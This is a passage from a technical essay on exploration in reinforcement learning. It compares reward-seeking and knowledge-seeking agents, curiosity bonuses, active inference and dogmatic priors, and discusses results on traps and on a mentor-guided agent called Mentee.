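The abstracts of the later 2019 versions support this second reading. In October, Peterson and Verstynen made information a separate objective and claimed to maximise "total value with no regret". In November, they acknowledged a proof that exploring with a specific goal always has some regret, and claimed a no-regret solution only for the competition between reward and information. So their result doesn't conflict with the lower bound, which counts only lost reward.

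Even ordinary regret would be small on the sparse bandit. With ten arms, an agent that chooses at random loses only 0.009 rewards per pull on average, or 4.5 over 500 pulls, so near-zero regret on this task is weak evidence of efficient exploration.

The main text of the 2022 version no longer claims zero regret. Peterson and Verstynen accept that their theory is a sleight of hand, since it replaces a problem that can't be solved with a related one that can. They add that only evidence can show whether the replacement is useful, either for describing animal behavior or for machine learning.

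### Expected free energy

Active inference treats choosing an action as a kind of statistical inference. The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution over observations, p\*(o), which gives high probability to what the agent wants to observe. An unwanted observation then counts as a surprising one, and the agent acts to avoid surprise. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write the quantity it minimises, the expected free energy of an action a, as

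G(a) = −E[ ln p\*(o) ] − IG(a)

The expectation is over the observations the agent predicts. IG(a) is the expected information gain about the hidden state of the world, in nats. An action has low expected free energy if it is likely to bring preferred observations, information, or both.

For the two arms, suppose the agent's preference for a payout r is proportional to e^(βr), where a larger β means a stronger preference for high payouts. Ignoring a constant shared by both arms, the safe arm scores 0.5β. The untested arm scores 0.4β for its expected payout and 0.67 for information (0.97 bits, converted to nats). With β = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 1.07, so the agent tests the arm. After that there is nothing left to learn, so the information term is zero for both arms and the agent prefers whichever pays more. The agent switches from exploring to exploiting as it learns, even though the formula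 stays the same.

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the information term can produce two kinds of exploration. An agent that is unsure what situation it is in looks for observations whose meaning it already understands, as a hunting bird flies to a vantage point to locate its prey. An agent that is unsure how the world works tries things whose results it can't yet predict. The paper illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with not knowing whether there is milk in one's tea and not knowing what milky tea tastes like.

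They simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. One arm always holds a small reward. The other, risky arm holds a large reward some of the time, and the rat estimates how often by counting the outcomes. If it starts with a count of one for each outcome, a win on its first visit moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67, but after ten wins and ten losses, another win moves it only from 0.50 to 0.52. The risky arm therefore offers less information with each visit. The rat favours that arm at first because it is informative.

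In another version of the task, the chance of the large reward is sometimes high and sometimes low, and the rat can visit a place that reveals which. The two kinds of exploration can favor opposite choices. An agent has a reason to try an option whose odds it doesn't know. Once it knows that the option gives a reward exactly half the time, it has nothing more to learn about those odds and may avoid the option as a gamble.

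Minimising expected free energy doesn't by itself guarantee low regret. In the formulation Sweeney and colleagues describe, an agent with no habits that favour one action chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−γG). The constant γ controls how strongly the agent favours actions with low G. Suppose that β and γ are both 1, and the agent has learned that one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.5. It still pulls the worse arm 38% of the time, so its regret grows linearly with time. With γ = 10 it pulls the worse arm only 0.7% of the time, but regret still grows linearly unless γ increases as the agent learns.

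### Which objectives reward information

Researchers often add an information term to an agent's objective because it seems sensible and works. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, asked whether the term follows from anything more basic. They distinguish two ways of turning a preference distribution into a goal:

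Evidence objective: maximise E[ ln p\*(o) ]

Divergence objective: minimise KL( q(o) ‖ p\*(o) )

Here q(o) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe. Under an evidence objective, the agent tries to obtain the observations it prefers most. If the logarithm of its preference is proportional to reward, this is ordinary reward maximisation. Under a divergence objective, the agent tries to make the distribution of its future observations match the distribution it prefers. In one simulation where the preferences had two peaks, the evidence objective produced a forecast with a single sharp spike, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

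The information term comes from expanding the divergence:

−KL( q(o) ‖ p\*(o) ) = E[ ln p\*(o) ] + Ent(q)

An agent that minimises the divergence therefore also seeks high entropy in its future observations. That entropy is the sum of expected information gain and noise, as shown by the split of surprise in the previous section. So a divergence objective, unlike an evidence objective, contains an information term.

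The divergence also contains a noise term. Suppose an agent has equal preferences for 1,000 pictures and can watch either a screen that shows them at random or one that always shows the same picture. The agent can learn nothing from either screen. The random screen matches its preferences perfectly, while the fixed one has a divergence of about 10 bits, so an agent that minimizes divergence watches the random screen. Sweeney and colleagues show that expected free energy equals the divergence plus the expected noise, so the noise cancels out and an agent that minimizes expected free energy is indifferent between the screens.

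Millidge and colleagues go too far when they conclude that an evidence objective effectively requires an agent to minimise information gain. If the untested arm were 50% likely to be good, both arms would have an expected reward of 0.5, and a reward maximiser looking one step ahead would be indifferent between them. Its objective neither rewards nor penalises information. Their formulas also fix a sequence of actions in advance, which rules out the "try this arm, then decide" plans that lead a Bayes-optimal agent to explore.

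The divergence objective can also reduce the reward an agent earns. Millidge and colleagues point out that it explains probability matching, which people show in experiments. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, many people choose the worse option about 10% of the time, even after they have learned the odds. They then win 82% of the time instead of 90%, and this loss continues for as long as they play. Millidge and colleagues accept that this does worse on simple, unchanging bandits, but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for it in complex environments that change. When the preferences have one very sharp peak, the two objectives coincide.

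### How much reward is a bit worth?

An agent with two drives still has to choose one action at a time. When one arm offers more reward and the other more information, the agent has to decide how much reward to give up for a given amount of information. Critics can object that this means choosing the balance between exploration and exploitation, which separate drives were supposed to make unnecessary.

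The winner-take-all rule treats one unit of reward as equal to one unit of information. If the agent compares what it expects from each arm, with no boredom threshold, it explores, because the untested arm's 0.97 bits exceed the safe arm's reward of 0.5. If every payout is doubled, which only changes the unit of reward, the safe arm's reward of 1 exceeds 0.97 bits and the agent never tests the other arm. An ordinary reward seeker would behave the same in both cases. Changing the unit of information can also change the choice. If the safe arm's reward were 0.8, the agent would explore when it measured information in bits and exploit when it measured it in nats.

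Peterson and Verstynen have several replies. Their 2019 theory allows only rewards of 0 and 1, which fixes the unit of reward but not the unit of information. In 2022 they conjecture that reward and information are equally important for survival. Even if that is true of animals, it doesn't follow that one bit of information is worth one unit of reward. They also treat the boredom threshold as something an animal adjusts to its surroundings, and cite experiments in which people's boredom changed with how much they expected to learn. But they concede that they can't yet derive the best threshold for a given environment. In their 2019 simulations, the best threshold for one bandit was about nine million times the best one for another.

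Their most persuasive reply is an experiment in which they ran each agent with 1,000 randomly chosen settings. Their agent earned markedly more in total across all settings than the agents that explored for reward or used a bonus. If this holds generally, a poor choice of rate does less damage to their agent than to the others. The result depends on the ranges they drew the settings from, since a range with more bad values would make any agent look fragile.

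Sweeney and colleagues describe a more principled reply from active inference. If utility is the logarithm of the agent's preference for an observation, utility and information gain are both in nats, so the agent can add them without a conversion factor, but the exchange rate between them then depends on how strong the preferences are. The table shows the two arms' scores for three values of β, again leaving out the shared constant.

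| β | Safe arm | Untested arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | Explore |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.67 | Explore |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.67 | Exploit |

The agent stops exploring when β exceeds about 6.7, and whoever designs the agent has to pick β. A defender could say that β is part of what the agent wants, so nobody has to choose it separately. But in ordinary decision theory, doubling every utility leaves an agent's choices among gambles unchanged, so its known choices don't determine what β should be.

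Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, make the same complaint from within the theory. They object that it always gives reward and curiosity an equal and constant weight, which real animals may not do. Their own model scores an action as

U = E[reward] + c · E[information]

where the curiosity weight c can change over time and can even be negative. They simulated a choice between an option that always pays and one that pays half the time. Agents with a strong desire for reward and no curiosity preferred the certain option. Agents with c = 10 and no desire for reward preferred the uncertain one. With c = −10, the agents kept to whichever option they had happened to choose first, and about half of them settled on each. When Konaka and Naoki fitted the model to data from a rat, they found negative curiosity: the rat tended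 to stay with options it was more certain about.

Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) call curiosity a "common currency" for exploration, but they also say that an animal must balance it with drives such as hunger and safety.

Separate drives make planning easier, because the winner-take-all rule needs only the latest reward, the latest change in memory and a threshold, while a Bayes-optimal agent has to compare possible futures. But the two aims still conflict, and the exchange rate between reward and information determines which one the agent pursues.

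### Curiosity as a bonus

The more common way to combine the drives is to add them, giving the agent a reward of r + β · E, where β is now the weight of the curiosity bonus. Peterson and Verstynen reject this because it treats information as another kind of reward and leaves the original problem as hard as before. But their own winner-take-all rule can give up much more information for slightly more reward, which addition avoids. Suppose one arm offers 0.6 in reward and no information, and another offers 0.5 in reward and 0.5 bits. Under winner-take-all, the reward drive wins and the agent picks the first arm. With addition and β = 1, the agent picks the second arm, which scores 1.0 against 0.6 for the first.

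The weight is as hard to choose as the boredom threshold. In the 2019 simulations, the best β for the bandit with 121 arms was about 32 times the best β for the simplest bandit. Developers face a similar choice when they add an entropy bonus to a language model's task reward. Even if the weight is adjusted automatically, as in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, somebody has to choose the target entropy.

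A bonus for information has a clear advantage over a bonus for entropy or surprise because an agent can collect only a limited amount of it. Suppose an agent plans perfectly over a fixed number of steps and maximises expected reward plus β times its expected information gain. If it gives up some expected reward compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, it must gain at least as much in bonus, or it would have done better to copy that agent. Its total expected information gain can't exceed its initial uncertainty. The reward it expects to give up, by its own probabilities, is therefore at most β times that uncertainty, however long it acts.

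With fifty pulls and a 1% chance that the untested arm is good, testing it lowers expected reward by 0.245 and yields an expected 0.08 bits, so an agent with a bonus tests the arm only if β is above about 3. With β = 4, the bonus can lower the agent's expected reward by at most 0.32. If the untested arm is good, the agent finds it and earns 50 instead of 25.

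## How far the argument depends on what the agent already knows

A knowledge seeker tests the arm that has a 1% chance of being good because it expects to gain 0.08 bits. It calculates that figure from its own probabilities, and the same is true of every amount of information in the argument that exploration is exploitation. With a different prior, the agent could expect to gain more from the same pull, less, or nothing. So it needs beliefs about its environment before it can seek knowledge of it, and bad beliefs can lead it to explore the wrong places.

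### What one toss is worth

For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the value of a toss depends on how sure the agent already is about which probability is correct.

| Probability that the coin favours heads | Expected gain from the next toss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.211 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 |
| 0.999 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the coin favours heads, and is wrong. There is a 73% chance that the next three tosses all land tails, which would lower the agent's probability that the coin favours heads from 0.99 to 0.12. A few tosses would teach it a great deal, but it cannot know this in advance, so it values the next toss at only 0.025 bits.

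How much an agent expects to learn depends as much on which hypotheses it considers as on the probabilities it assigns them. An agent whose only hypothesis is that the coin is fair expects to learn nothing from a toss, while one that considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely expects to learn 0.28 bits from the first toss. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through this second case for two arms with unknown payout probabilities, and finds that after n pulls of an arm, the expected gain from another pull is roughly proportional to 1/n. For the coin, it is about 0.007 bits after 100 tosses. The sum of these gains has no limit, so the agent can go on learning about one coin forever, whereas an agent with two hypotheses can gain at most one bit.

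One reason Aslanides gives for studying knowledge seekers is that knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". That exception is large, because someone who builds a knowledge seeker doesn't have to decide what to reward but still has to decide what the agent considers possible. Exploring and exploiting coincide under every prior, because the agent uses the same beliefs to judge both. But exploration that is best by the agent's own probabilities may be poor by anyone else's, and an agent that is certain of something false expects to learn nothing from checking it.

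### Small gains still count

A prior that makes information look scarce does less harm to a knowledge seeker than to a reward seeker. A knowledge seeker compares information only with other information, so it will toss the coin to gain 0.025 bits, or even a millionth of that, if the alternative is the safe arm.

If the agent has richer sources of information, it uses them first. Suppose it looks one step ahead and has two coins, one on which its odds are even and another on which they are 99 to 1. It tosses the first coin until heads or tails leads by three, which takes fewer than four tosses on average. Another toss of that coin is then worth 0.003 bits, so the agent switches to the second coin.

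Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward seeker does better to try the second action at the start than never to try it. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Trying it again later then has an expected discounted average reward of at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the reward seeker has no reason to try again. A knowledge seeker with the same prior still has a reason. By step 200, there is about a 0.5% chance that the second action has begun to give 1, so trying it would give the agent about 0.04 bits of information on average,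 while it would learn nothing from the first action.

### Dogmatic priors

A suitably chosen prior can make a reward seeker follow any policy at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct one. They pick a computable policy π and imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly as the agent's original mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If it ever does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

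ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. The agent's probability for ν is then 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, leaving the policy can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent keeps to π as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.05, for example, it is 95% sure that leaving means hell. It will accept an average reward of 0.06 per step forever, even if it could get 1 by doing something else.

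Experience doesn't weaken this belief. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so its observations are not evidence for or against hell. It could test the belief only by deviating from the policy. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The prior still gives a positive probability to every environment in the class, including those without a hell. A system that only predicts a sequence would eventually overcome a bias of this kind because it receives the same data whatever it believes, whereas an agent's beliefs affect which data it gets.

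Aslanides shows the effect in simulation. The agent assigns a 99% probability to the neighbouring tiles being traps, so it doesn't move and never learns that the maze has no traps.

The problem is still open for more elaborate agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that are part of the world they model, so their own actions are evidence about what kind of world it is. Such an agent can believe that merely departing from its usual policy is strong evidence that it is in a world with little reward. According to the paper, overcoming dogmatic beliefs while exploring safely is a critical open challenge.

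### Would dogma hold a knowledge seeker?

No published work seems to answer this question. The closest result is the theorem by Orseau and colleagues about predicting the outcomes of actions the agent doesn't take. Leike and Hutter suggest that adding an exploration component similar to a knowledge seeker can ease the problem for AIXI. The rest of this subsection is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

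A reward-seeking agent avoids hell because hell gives no reward, but a knowledge-seeking agent can gain information by finding out whether hell exists. Suppose that one step off the policy would settle the question. With ε = 0.05, the agent's uncertainty about hell is 0.28 bits, and this stays constant while it follows the policy. The agent has a reason to wait, because in hell it would observe the same thing forever and lose whatever it could still learn by following the policy. But if its prior has finite entropy, the amount it can still learn from the policy shrinks towards zero. Once that amount is below 0.28 bits, leaving at once is better than never leaving, so the dogmatic prior can delay the agent's departure but can't prevent it permanently.

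A prior designed to stop a knowledge seeker from exploring would instead make it expect to learn nothing off the path. If every hypothesis in the agent's class makes the same predictions about what lies there, the expected gain is zero and the agent has no reason to look. Then either the agent is right or the true environment isn't in its class. If the true environment is in the class and differs from the others there, the expected gain is positive, however small.

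How long the agent puts off a small gain in knowledge depends on what else it can learn. Suppose the path offers only the coin with two possible biases, and the agent sees one chance in a million that a step off the path would reveal something new. That step is worth 0.00002 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead leaves the path when heads or tails leads by six, which happens after seven or eight tosses on average. At one chance in a billion, it leaves after about eleven. But if the coin could have any bias, the value of a toss falls much more slowly, and the agent leaves after about 34,000 tosses at one chance in a million and 23 million tosses at one in a billion. If the path supplied a new coin at every step, the agent might never leave, but it would keep learning.

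Leike and Hutter describe another bad prior that would affect both kinds of agent. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, they choose a programming language in which every program starts with a random code that scrambles the meaning of the agent's actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so every policy has the same expected reward and, by the same symmetry, the same expected information gain. Anything a knowledge seeker with this prior did would count as both perfect exploration and perfect exploitation. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this language is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, but say that no answer is in sight to the question of which language to choose.

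### One maze, two models

The two models that Aslanides used for the 10-by-10 maze show how much an ordinary difference in prior knowledge can matter. The single-source model had one hypothesis for each possible position of the rewarding tile. With 100 equally likely positions, the agent would start with about 6.6 bits of uncertainty, so it could gain at most that much information. The other model treated the contents of each tile as a separate unknown.

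The same step has different values under these models. Under the single-source model, visiting a tile with a 1% chance of being the rewarding one is worth about 0.056 bits, given that the rewarding tile gives a reward only three times out of four. If the agent could rule out half the tiles, visiting one of the others would be worth more, about 0.096 bits. With independent tiles, what the agent discovers at one tile doesn't change the value of visiting another.

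With independent tiles, the KL-KSA had visited over 90% of the maze by step 100. In one run it first reached the rewarding tile at step 72, then moved on to the tiles it hadn't seen. By step 200 it had long since visited every tile, but it kept exploring because its beliefs about them were still slightly uncertain.

The reward seeker gave up a lot of reward by searching longer under this model. The rewarding tile gave 100 three times out of four, and each move subtracted 1. An agent that had found the tile and then searched elsewhere for ten steps would lose about 760 on average. The search made sense under the agent's model because every unvisited tile had a high probability of being another source of reward.

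The independent-tile model isn't better for knowledge seekers in general. The single-source model was true, so an agent that relied on it lost nothing by leaving tiles unvisited. If the maze had contained a second source, that agent could have found it only by chance, while an agent using the independent-tile model would have looked for it.

### When the true environment is not in the class

The theory assumes that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in the setup. If the class does not contain the true environment, the agent can gain information by its own measure while learning something false.

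Suppose the coin is in fact fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. With a fair coin, it takes nine tosses on average for one side to get three ahead. The agent is then 99.9% sure of one hypothesis, and is equally likely to have settled on either. By its own calculation, it has gained 0.985 of the one bit available. It would now rather toss a second coin on which its odds are only 99 to 1, so it leaves the first coin believing that one side comes up nine times out of ten.

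If the agent does come back, more tosses don't help much. After 100 tosses the lead is typically about eight, which gives odds of tens of millions to one. The lead sometimes returns to zero, making the agent uncertain again, but the agent can never conclude that the coin is fair.

The theory deals with this by making the class as large as possible. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, which covers any coin whose bias a program can calculate. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so if two such agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment, and neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. Leike calls this the grain of truth problem, because a Bayesian agent learns to predict other agents if its prior gives their policies positive probability. He solves it in theory by constructing a larger class that contains the agents that reason about it, though no program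 can compute these agents exactly.

### Hypotheses that no experience can separate

Even if the agent's hypothesis class contains the truth, some uncertainty may be permanent. An agent that suspects emeralds will turn blue next Tuesday can check that day. But it may also suspect that they will turn blue on Wednesday, Thursday or any later day, so some of these hypotheses always remain untested. Aslanides concludes that in the most general classes, we can't expect the agent's beliefs to settle on a single hypothesis.

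Different hypotheses may give the same probabilities to every percept after every possible action. No experiment can distinguish them, so the agent expects to gain no information by trying. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent's expected information gain can go to zero while the entropy of its beliefs does not. A knowledge seeker may therefore run out of useful experiments and still not know which hypothesis is correct. This doesn't harm its predictions, because the remaining hypotheses agree about everything it could observe.

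### Traps

A reward seeker and a knowledge seeker should avoid different traps. A room that gives the maximum reward forever but always looks the same is a trap for a knowledge seeker, while a prison with a good library might not be, even if the reward there is low. Orseau and colleagues say that their agent avoids inescapable traps. It does so because it would lose the chance to learn more by entering one.

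To avoid a trap, the agent must already suspect that it is one. Suppose a lever works only today. With probability q it traps the agent somewhere it will learn nothing more, and otherwise it has no effect. The rest of the environment still has R bits to teach. If the agent leaves the lever alone, it expects R bits. If it pulls the lever, it finds out whether the lever is a trap, which is worth Ent(q), the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability q, and it keeps the other R bits only with probability 1 − q. It therefore pulls if

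Ent(q) > q · R

| Probability of a trap (q) | Information from pulling (bits) | The agent pulls if R is below (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 21.4 |

So an agent with more than about 21 bits left to gain elsewhere refuses even a one-in-a-million risk of being trapped. But q is the agent's own estimate, and it can be wrong. If the lever is certain to trap the agent but the agent puts the chance at 1%, it will pull the lever when it has fewer than 8 bits left to gain elsewhere.

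If the lever stays available, a patient agent does better to learn everything else first and pull the lever last. Once nothing else is left to learn, any doubt about the lever is a reason to pull it. Only an agent that is already certain the lever is a trap gains nothing by pulling it.

Whether the agent can learn about a trap without entering it depends on the structure of its hypothesis class. If its hypotheses connect what happens to a stone thrown into a pit with what would happen to the agent, it can learn about the pit by throwing a stone. If the two outcomes are independent under its hypotheses, as the tiles are in the independent-tile model, it can learn what would happen to it only by jumping in.

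### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that thorough exploration is dangerous. Their theorem covers reward seekers that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In the strong form of the theorem, with probability 1, any event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They compare this with a mental hospital, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

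The core of the proof is a "try everything" lemma:

1. Suppose the agent keeps returning to some situation, but tries a certain risky plan there only n times in its whole life.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one until the plan's next trial and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never finds out about the reward, and in the second environment it falls short of the best policy forever.
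4. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop after n trials, whatever n is.

If each trial has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that limit is about 37% after 1,000 trials and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. An agent that had found one could stop exploring and still approach the best possible value. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and the inquisitive agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019 all try everything, even where a heaven exists. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that only have to be optimal on average over time: either the event happens or opportunities for it stop arising regularly. Given these results, Cohen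 and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

The theorems are about reward, so they don't directly cover a pure knowledge seeker. A similar argument seems to apply if the agent's prior has finite entropy and includes the environments in step 2. Until the agent makes the next trial, the hypothesis that this trial would reveal something new keeps its weight relative to the truth, so the trial's expected information gain stays above some minimum. The expected gain from everything else eventually falls below that minimum, so the agent makes the trial, and later the next one. This holds even if heaven is possible, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy can't expect to gain information without limit.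 If this inference is correct, the agent described by Orseau and colleagues only delays entering an uncertain trap.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never chooses its own exploratory actions. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its mixture. Otherwise, it lets a mentor choose, who might be a person or an older system that people trust. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at the task, but must know how to avoid dangers.

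Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn about both from following the mentor for m steps, for every m. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Like the inquisitive agent's probability of exploring, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, Mentee collects at least as much reward as its mentor would from the same position. The proof requires that Mentee's effective horizon stay bounded and that its hypothesis classes include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

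Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 maze where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to its mentor on about 7% of its steps. The test suited Mentee because the traps were the only danger in the maze and its mentor knew where all of them were.

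In this design, the mentor supplies the knowledge of traps that the agent's prior lacks. Cohen and colleagues compare this arrangement to childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can recover from most mistakes while her beliefs become accurate. They don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. When it acts for reward, it relies on its own predictions, and it may still enter a trap if it generalises badly from what the mentor showed it.

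## Whether trade-offs return inside pure exploration

A knowledge seeker that puts off testing a possible trap until it has learned what it can elsewhere is weighing information now against information later. A sceptic can therefore say that seeking only knowledge has just moved the dilemma from reward to information. The agent has to choose between a source of information it knows and a search that might lead to a better one, much as a reward seeker has to choose between reward now and a test that might bring more reward later.

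### A library that may not be there

Suppose an agent stands beside a source that gives it 0.3 bits of information per step. For example, each step might settle a new yes-or-no question whose answer the agent already thought about 95% likely. Three steps away there may be a library, where each step would settle a question the agent considers equally likely to go either way, for a gain of 1 bit. The agent thinks the probability that the library exists is 0.2. It learns nothing while walking. After three steps, it needs one more step to find out whether the library is there, and if it isn't, the agent walks back to the first source.

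Finding out whether the library exists is worth 0.722 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability 0.2. If the agent has T steps left (at least seven) and counts them all equally, it can expect the trip to bring

0.722 + 0.2 · (T − 4) + 0.8 · 0.3 · (T − 7) = 0.44T − 1.758

bits, while staying brings 0.3T.

| Steps left | Stay (bits) | Go and look (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
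| 12 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 42.2 |

The trip is worthwhile if the agent has at least 13 steps. An agent that looks only one step ahead never sets out, however long it has, because it learns nothing from the first step of the walk. An agent that always looks 12 steps ahead never sets out either, so over 1,000 steps it gains 300 bits, whereas it could expect 438 if it made the trip.

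Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, write the value of an action for an agent that only wants to learn as

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[ v(h, a, o) ]

Here g is the information the agent expects from action a after history h. The second term is the most it can expect to learn afterwards, averaged over the observations o that the action might bring. They say the agent must balance the two terms, which is what the sceptic claims.

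### One aim, spread over time

The reply is that both terms are amounts of the same thing. An agent that knew for certain that the library existed would still have to choose between the near source and the far one. With T steps left, it would gain T − 3 bits by going and 0.3T bits by staying, so it would go if T were at least five. It would then be giving up some information now to get more later, even though it knew where the information was. Any agent whose actions have delayed effects has to make this kind of choice, whatever it values.

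*Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* (Little and Sommer, 2013) points to the same problem in foraging. An animal feeding in one patch has to decide when to leave for another. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, it should leave once the current patch yields no more than the average over all patches, after allowing for travel. This decision can be hard even though the animal is comparing only amounts of food.

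The sceptic has a better case when the library is uncertain, since the agent then chooses between a known source and an untested one, as in the example with two arms. But checking whether a source is informative also provides information, so the test counts towards the agent's goal. A reward seeker that can earn 0.3 per step nearby and 1 per step in the possible library earns nothing by finding out whether the library is there. With T steps left, its trip is worth only 0.44T − 2.48, so it goes only when T is at least 18. With between 13 and 17 steps left, only the knowledge seeker goes to look.

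A knowledge seeker can still leave some things unexplored. If the library had a probability of only 1%, the agent would need 292 steps to justify the trip. With γ = 0.9 and the original probability of 20%, staying is worth 3.00 bits and going is worth 2.99, so an agent beside a source that yielded 0.3 bits per step forever would never find out about the library. This is Orseau's "good enough effect" with bits in place of reward. The argument that a knowledge seeker's predictions become accurate for every policy excludes this case by assuming a prior of finite entropy. Under such a prior, the agent can't expect 0.3 bits per step forever, and once the near source yields less, the library becomes worth a visit.

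Information also differs from reward in how it adds up. Sun and colleagues, like Peterson and Verstynen, measure it as the divergence between the agent's new beliefs and its old ones. If the coin with two possible biases lands heads and then tails, an agent that began with even odds gains 0.53 bits and then 0.74, or 1.27 in all. Yet it is back at even odds and has learned nothing about the coin overall. Sun and colleagues show that such gains add up correctly only in expectation, while the agent is planning. An agent that counts each gain as a reward after receiving it can build up a large total by changing its beliefs back and forth.

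### Planned and short-sighted learning

The library example was designed so that a short-sighted agent would do badly. Sun and colleagues tested how much planning helps in a simulated world of 60 states. The world had a cluster of five states at each end, where the agent's two actions had random results with unknown probabilities. A corridor of 50 states joined the clusters, and moves along it were fully predictable, so almost everything worth learning was at the two ends.

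Exact planning required too much computation, so Sun and colleagues used an approximation. At every step, the agent treats its current beliefs as fixed and finds the best plan as if each action would always teach it as much as it would now. It takes the first step of that plan, updates its beliefs and plans again. They prove that the ratio between the approximate and exact values approaches 1 as the agent gains experience, if the world has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other.

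They compared this planner with three other strategies over 4,000 steps:

- An agent that moved at random had trouble getting through the corridor.
- An agent that used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions without modelling the world, received its information gains as rewards. It never left the first cluster, because after a few tries the moves into the corridor had almost nothing to teach it.
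- A greedy agent always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain. It travelled back and forth between the clusters.
- The planner also travelled back and forth, and it gained information faster than the others, especially early on.

Sun and colleagues plot one typical run of each strategy and give no averages, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The greedy agent did eventually cross the corridor, probably because it kept switching to the moves it had tried least, since an agent learns slightly more from a move it has made less often, even a predictable one. In the library example, the agent learns nothing from the walk and the information from the near source never declines, so this effect would not help a greedy agent.

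Little and Sommer ran a larger comparison, using 200 worlds of each of three kinds, in which the agent had to learn where each action led from each state. They scored the agent by its missing information, the total divergence between the true probabilities and its estimates.

Little and Sommer's comparison included an agent that could jump to any state before each action. The greedy choice, the action with the largest expected gain, is optimal for that agent because an action's expected gain falls with every trial and no choice affects which actions are available next. An ordinary agent has to plan because it must travel between states. Little and Sommer measured how much having to travel hinders a greedy agent's learning by the relative gap between its learning curve and that of the agent that can jump.

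| World | Structure | Cost of travel | Greedy compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 states, 4 actions with random results | 0.02 | No better |
| 1-2-3 | 10 states, 3 actions that lead to one, two or three places | 1.27 | Better |
| Maze | 36 rooms, 4 unreliable moves, 30 transporters to a single room | 2.59 | No better |

They then tested an agent that planned ten steps ahead, also treating its current beliefs as fixed. Planning helped most in the mazes and moderately in the 1-2-3 worlds. It helped very little in the dense worlds, where even random moves came close to the best possible rate of learning. Ten steps was usually less than the average distance between two rooms in a maze. Little and Sommer suggest that planning still worked there because informative rooms tend to be near each other, and because the agent could head for a distant room that it had some chance of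 reaching within ten steps.

The planner had to choose its actions using the same incomplete model it was trying to improve, but this mattered little. A version that planned with the true probabilities did better only in the mazes, and the difference was small compared with the gain from planning.

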